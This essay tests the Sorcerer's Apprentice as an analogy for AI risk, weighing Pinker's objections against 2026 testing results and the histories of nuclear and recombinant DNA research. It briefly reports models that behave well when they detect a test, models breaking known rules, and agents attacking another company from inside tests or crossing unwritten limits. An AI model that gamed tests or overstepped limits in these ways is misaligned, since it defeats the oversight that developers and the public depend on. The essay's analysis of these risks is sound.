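Applying the story to a real technology is an argument by analogy. It gives us reason to expect a similar result only if the technology shares the features that caused the flood. A robot vacuum cleaner looks more like the broom than Knight Capital's trading router does, but the router is the better match because it kept trading after it had filled its orders.

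### The features that produce the flood

The flood happens directly because the broom has no limit and the apprentice cannot stop it. Nobody catches the mistake in time because the broom works at full power on its first use, the apprentice runs no trial, nobody warns him, and there is no one else in the house who might know the word to stop it.

Engineers can remove all four. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor by drawing out a control rod a little at a time, while Fermi compared each reading with his prediction. The reactor reached about half a watt, less than a torch bulb uses. Three men stood by with buckets of cadmium solution to stop the reaction if necessary, and the physicist Norman Hilberry held an axe to cut the rope holding up an emergency rod. Dropping the rod would have helped stop the reaction, whereas the apprentice made his problem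 worse by splitting the broom in two.

Few inventors are that careful, but most new products arrive more gradually than the broom. AI agents are a mixed case:

| Feature of the story | A new medicine | An AI agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full power on first use | A few dozen volunteers take small doses first | A user can give an agent access to live data on the first day |
| No trial | The maker runs several rounds of trials before selling it | Developers and outside bodies test the model, which may recognise a test |
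| No warning | The leaflet lists known side effects | Leading researchers have issued public warnings |
| No second operator | A doctor prescribes it and a pharmacist checks the prescription | Often nobody approves each step |

The biggest difference between AI and the poem is that AI's developers have been warned. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Developers can't claim ignorance as the apprentice could, but warnings reduce the danger only if someone acts on them.

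Safeguards can combine to powerful effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trials catch 90% of dangerous faults, warnings lead people to catch half of the rest, and a second operator catches 80% of what remains:

*share of faults that get through = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01*

Only one fault in a hundred gets past all three safeguards, but this assumes that they fail independently. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, the people who issue warnings and the second operator may be relying on the same reassuring trial results. In the worst case, they catch nothing that the trials missed, and ten faults in a hundred get through.

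A technology that lacks all four features of the story can still be dangerous, because their absence rules out only one route to disaster. A medicine, for example, can pass careful trials and still cause an illness that takes twenty years to appear.

### Pinker's case against disaster stories

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who tell such stories leave out the safeguards. He argued this in an essay for *Possible Minds* (2019), John Brockman's edited collection of responses to Norbert Wiener.

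The passage that names the Sorcerer's Apprentice is in Brockman's introduction to the essay. Brockman quotes Pinker's remark that it is easy to picture a catastrophe in "the probability-free zone of our imaginations", and that somebody will always want to hear about it. He then lists such scares over the centuries, including Pandora, Faust, the apprentice, Frankenstein, the population bomb and the Y2K bug.

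In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker traces modern warnings about technology back to the Romantics and perhaps to Prometheus, Pandora and Faust. He also mentions Wiener's allusions to the monkey's paw, the genie and King Midas. He doesn't mention the apprentice, but one of his examples, an AI that maintains the water level behind a dam and drowns a town, closely resembles the broom.

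Frightening stories always find an audience, so how often people repeat this one is little reason to trust it. But that doesn't make the danger any smaller, because true warnings frighten people too.

Pinker's main argument is about institutions. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told a class that included Pinker not to work on speech recognition, because its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Pinker answers that freedom of thought has varied with laws and norms, and hardly at all with technology. Governments jailed and guillotined thinkers when people still wrote with quill pens, while rich democracies that could have put a camera in every bedroom have not done so. He thinks prophets of disaster go wrong because they consider the machine and forget the society around it. The ballad does leave society out, since the boy is alone in the house.

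Pinker then calls the fear of an over-literal AI self-refuting. It assumes that people are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that the machine could work out how to rewire brains but would misunderstand its makers. Pinker argues that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, and that engineers develop a technology in steps, test it before use and keep adjusting it. He points out that death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.

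The claim about meaning is hard to reconcile with another passage in the essay. Pinker answers the fear that clever machines will want to rule us by writing that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." By the same reasoning, a machine can understand what we want without wanting to do it. Some models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested in 2026 showed that they knew a rule and then broke it. Pinker was largely right that a capable system would understand its orders, but the danger he dismissed doesn't depend on the system misunderstanding them.

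The accident figures raise a more serious problem. By Pinker's own account, governments and engineers used feedback from accident statistics to make technology safer, so people had to die before others could learn. This works for cars because each crash is small and resembles earlier ones, and engineers survive to study it. It doesn't work for an accident so large that nobody gets a second attempt, and works poorly for a product that its makers replace every few months.

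### What 2026 showed about testing

Pinker mocked the idea that engineers would one morning hand total control of the world to untested machines. They haven't, and developers of the leading models do test them. *AI #195* (Zvi, 2026), an issue of a weekly review of AI news, mentions the system card, or developer's test report, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models and the company's "somewhat embedded evaluators".

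But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own tests. Pinker's sequence, in which engineers test a product before using it, depends on the test being harmless. Testing an agent that can act on the outside world is already a kind of use, and it is only as safe as the barriers around the test. Fermi's team tested at half a watt, while OpenAI's agents were capable enough in training to break into another company.

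Some insiders also doubt how seriously companies take safety. Jan Leike, who led alignment at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, complaining that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as the writer Andrew Doyle recalls. People can share this concern without believing in superintelligence. Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames the laboratories for "reckless experiments". He thinks they seem incapable of reforming themselves, so he advocates intervention.

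Other events of 2026 favour Pinker. PocketOS recovered its data, and its cloud host added a delay to make the same accident harder to repeat. This is the feedback he describes, and it worked within weeks. So far, the record supports his view that people learn from small accidents, but not his confidence that safe tests will come before those accidents.

Pinker's estimate of the technology is out of date. In 2019 he wrote that AI was nowhere near general intelligence and succeeded only where no stepwise or abstract reasoning was needed. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast "AI 2027", replied in October. His *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) argues that Pinker also doubted in 2022 and 2023 that AI would improve much, and that later models kept proving him wrong. The dispute in 2022 was over models that could not add one trophy to two, but in 2026 an OpenAI model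 solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This progress bears on the analogy because a feeble broom can't flood a house, but it doesn't affect Pinker's argument about institutions.

Pinker still does not share Alexander's fears. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", although the subtitle describes AI's dangers as real. In November he published a long essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with a passage from "AI 2027" in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. According to Robbins (2026), in the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, both men accept that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it.

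Under that division, Goethe's ballad belongs with safety. The broom has no plan and hides nothing, and the damage is a flooded house that can be cleaned up. A writer who uses the story to predict human extinction needs support for that prediction from outside the story.

### Thought experiments and our own intuitions

Erik J. Larson raises a broader objection to the best-known modern counterpart of the broom, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser". This imaginary AI is told to make paper clips and turns everything within reach into them, including people. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026), Larson argues that we learn less about AI from such thought experiments than about our own intuitions and fears. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) takes the same view of stories in which an AI develops a will to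 survive.

Larson starts with the philosophy of mind, where thought experiments are common because observation alone can hardly settle the central problem. In 1714 Leibniz asked his readers to imagine walking into a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. Inside, he said, they would find parts pushing against one another and nothing to explain a perception. Most readers agree, but this may only show what they expect a mind to look like.

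Goethe's apprentice takes the broom for a spiteful creature, which is the mistake Larson warns about. The spite he sees reflects his own fear, so the poem gives readers no reason to be afraid of malicious machines.

Yet Larson also discusses Newton, whose thought experiment did teach people about the world. Newton wondered whether the force that pulls an apple down also holds the Moon in its orbit, an idea that could have failed when checked against the Moon's actual motion. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it should be 60 × 60 = 3,600 times weaker there. An apple falls about 4.9 metres in its first second, so the Moon should take a minute to fall that far towards the Earth. Its orbit does curve by about that much in a minute.

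The parable can also lead to tests. Soares's version suggests that an agent built to finish its task will cross limits that nobody wrote down, and testers can count how often agents do this. Gray Swan ran such a test and found very large differences between models, which nobody could have predicted from the poem or their intuitions about it. Larson's objection therefore holds against people who rely on the story alone, but it is much weaker against those who use the story to decide what to measure.

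Pinker has a related complaint about long chains of reasoning. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him accusing people who fear AI of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Each uncertain assumption does make an argument less likely to hold. An argument with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has a 33% chance of holding all the way through. A parable makes this easy to overlook, because the reader can get from the broom to the end of the world in one sentence. But other arguments may lead to the same conclusion, so the probability that it is true could be higher than 33%.

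### The apprentice and the atom

Nuclear technology provides a longer record for examining the parable. In the early twentieth century, the chemist Frederick Soddy said that a man who could unleash the energy in atoms "could destroy the earth if he chose". The physicist Ernest Rutherford spoke of some fool in a laboratory who might unknowingly blow up the universe. The comparison with the sorcerer's apprentice comes not from either scientist but from a 1991 article in the IAEA Bulletin, the magazine of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The article describes what was new in this fear: the apprentice "would no longer endanger only himself, but everybody".

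Whether Rutherford's fool could exist became a practical question before the first atomic bomb test in 1945. According to Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), somebody asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei release energy when forced together hard enough, and the physicists needed to know whether one such reaction would set off the next. They calculated a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust the answer because the laws governing nuclear reactions were fairly simple and well understood.

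The atomic bomb would not have ignited the atmosphere even if physicists had taken no precautions and never calculated the risk. Their fear was mistaken, but they were right to check it, and they had equations to check it with. AI developers have nothing comparable for predicting what a language model will do.

The worst nuclear harm so far came from people who were in full control. The crews that bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 knew what the weapon was for, and it worked as intended. The parable is about an apprentice who forgets the word that stops his spell, so it doesn't help in thinking about deliberate harm like this.

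The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is much more like the ballad. During a test, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods had graphite ends, which briefly raised the reactor's power as the rods went in, so the remedy made things worse, as the apprentice's hatchet did. Soviet engineers modified the rods in their other reactors of the same design only after the disaster, despite decades of warnings that likened people working with atomic energy to the apprentice.

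People also choose their parable to suit their conclusion. When Disney made a film in the 1950s to promote atomic energy, it already owned the most famous version of the apprentice story, but it used the tale of the fisherman and the genie, in which the man outwits the spirit. Genealogies of Modernity's *Science, Magic, and the Atom in Tomorrowland* argues that treating the atom as a living creature shifted responsibility from the American state to a particle. The officials who promoted peaceful atomic power abroad had less control than the fisherman. They could not set the pace or direction of Japan's nuclear ambitions, according to Nautilus' *The Disneyfication of Atomic Power*.

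### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to join pieces of DNA from different organisms in a test tube. The public's fears owed more to *The Andromeda Strain*, a thriller about a deadly microbe, than to Goethe. But the danger was a more literal version of the apprentice's, since bacteria really do multiply by splitting in two, as his broom does. In *Another Asilomar?*, Russo writes that people worried most that disease-causing genes might turn *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, into a carrier of cancer.

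Unlike the apprentice, the molecular biologists leading the work started the debate over recombinant DNA themselves (Hardy, *Decoding the Great Recombinant DNA Debate*), and they agreed to a voluntary moratorium before anything had gone wrong. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. Donald Fredrickson, who was about to take charge of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), remembered the meeting as exciting and confusing (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). The scientists settled on precautions that increased with the estimated risk. For some experiments they required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

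This did not satisfy everyone. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the research for three months, then for three more, and set up a board of citizens to advise it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Time's *Doomsday*, from April 1977, reports that the biologist Robert Sinsheimer feared breaching an "evolutionary barrier" between species. The restrictions also drove some work away. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) describes how the Harvard biologist Thomas Maniatis moved his work to a more secure laboratory elsewhere and the new company Biogen put its first major laboratory in Geneva.

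The feared epidemic never came. In September 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy put off action on a federal law, and soon after, the NIH's advisory committee began to relax its rules. By 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by altered *E. coli*.

The precautions probably explain little of this good result. If they alone had been preventing an epidemic, accidents should have followed as the rules loosened and laboratories ran far more experiments. None occurred on anything like the scale people had feared. But the NIH relaxed the rules selectively and kept strict ones for work with dangerous organisms, so the record is reassuring only about ordinary experiments. The moratorium was still sensible, because in 1974 even the specialists did not know whether the altered cells posed any risk, and a pause let them find out more while giving up little.

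### When the harm does not happen

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may still have been right. Brockman's list includes the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Little went wrong that day, but programmers had spent years repairing the software, so we can't tell from the outcome alone whether the danger was imaginary or the repairs prevented it.

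A calculation with invented numbers shows how little such an outcome can prove. Suppose you think a warning is 50% likely to be right. If it is right, the harm has a 50% chance of happening each year without precautions and a 5% chance with them. If it is wrong, the harm can't happen at all. Then the harm doesn't happen:

| What people did | Chance of no harm if the warning is right | How likely the warning now is to be right |
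|---|---|---|
| Took precautions for a year | 95% | 48.7% |
| Took none for a year | 50% | 33.3% |
| Took none for ten years | 0.1% | 0.1% |

One safe year with precautions should barely change your view of how dangerous a tool is, while ten safe years without them should nearly settle the question. Recombinant DNA research moved some way towards the second case as its rules loosened. The absence of nuclear war is still closer to the first, because governments have kept up treaties, hotlines and locks on their weapons since the early decades of the Cold War.

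Luck complicates the nuclear case further. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's report of incoming American missiles was false, but another officer might have believed it. Anders Sandberg, who has lectured on calculating the risk of nuclear war, mentions in *Don't Worry* that observer selection might distort such estimates. Anyone alive to make an estimate looks back on a history without a war that killed everyone, however likely such a war was.

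Even so, some predictions of disaster were simply wrong. Doyle quotes an ecologist's forecast that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. People are still here, and this is not because of any precaution.

A warning is of little use if its supporters treat a disaster as proof and a quiet year as a sign that precautions worked. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that their critics in AI safety offer no standard argument to respond to. They are hardly neutral, since these critics think the three are doing work that will destroy the world. But anyone who issues a warning can meet the complaint by specifying the harm, a date, and how precautions would change the odds. Goethe's ballad specifies none of these, so no outcome could count against it, and its two centuries of popularity are not evidence that it is right.
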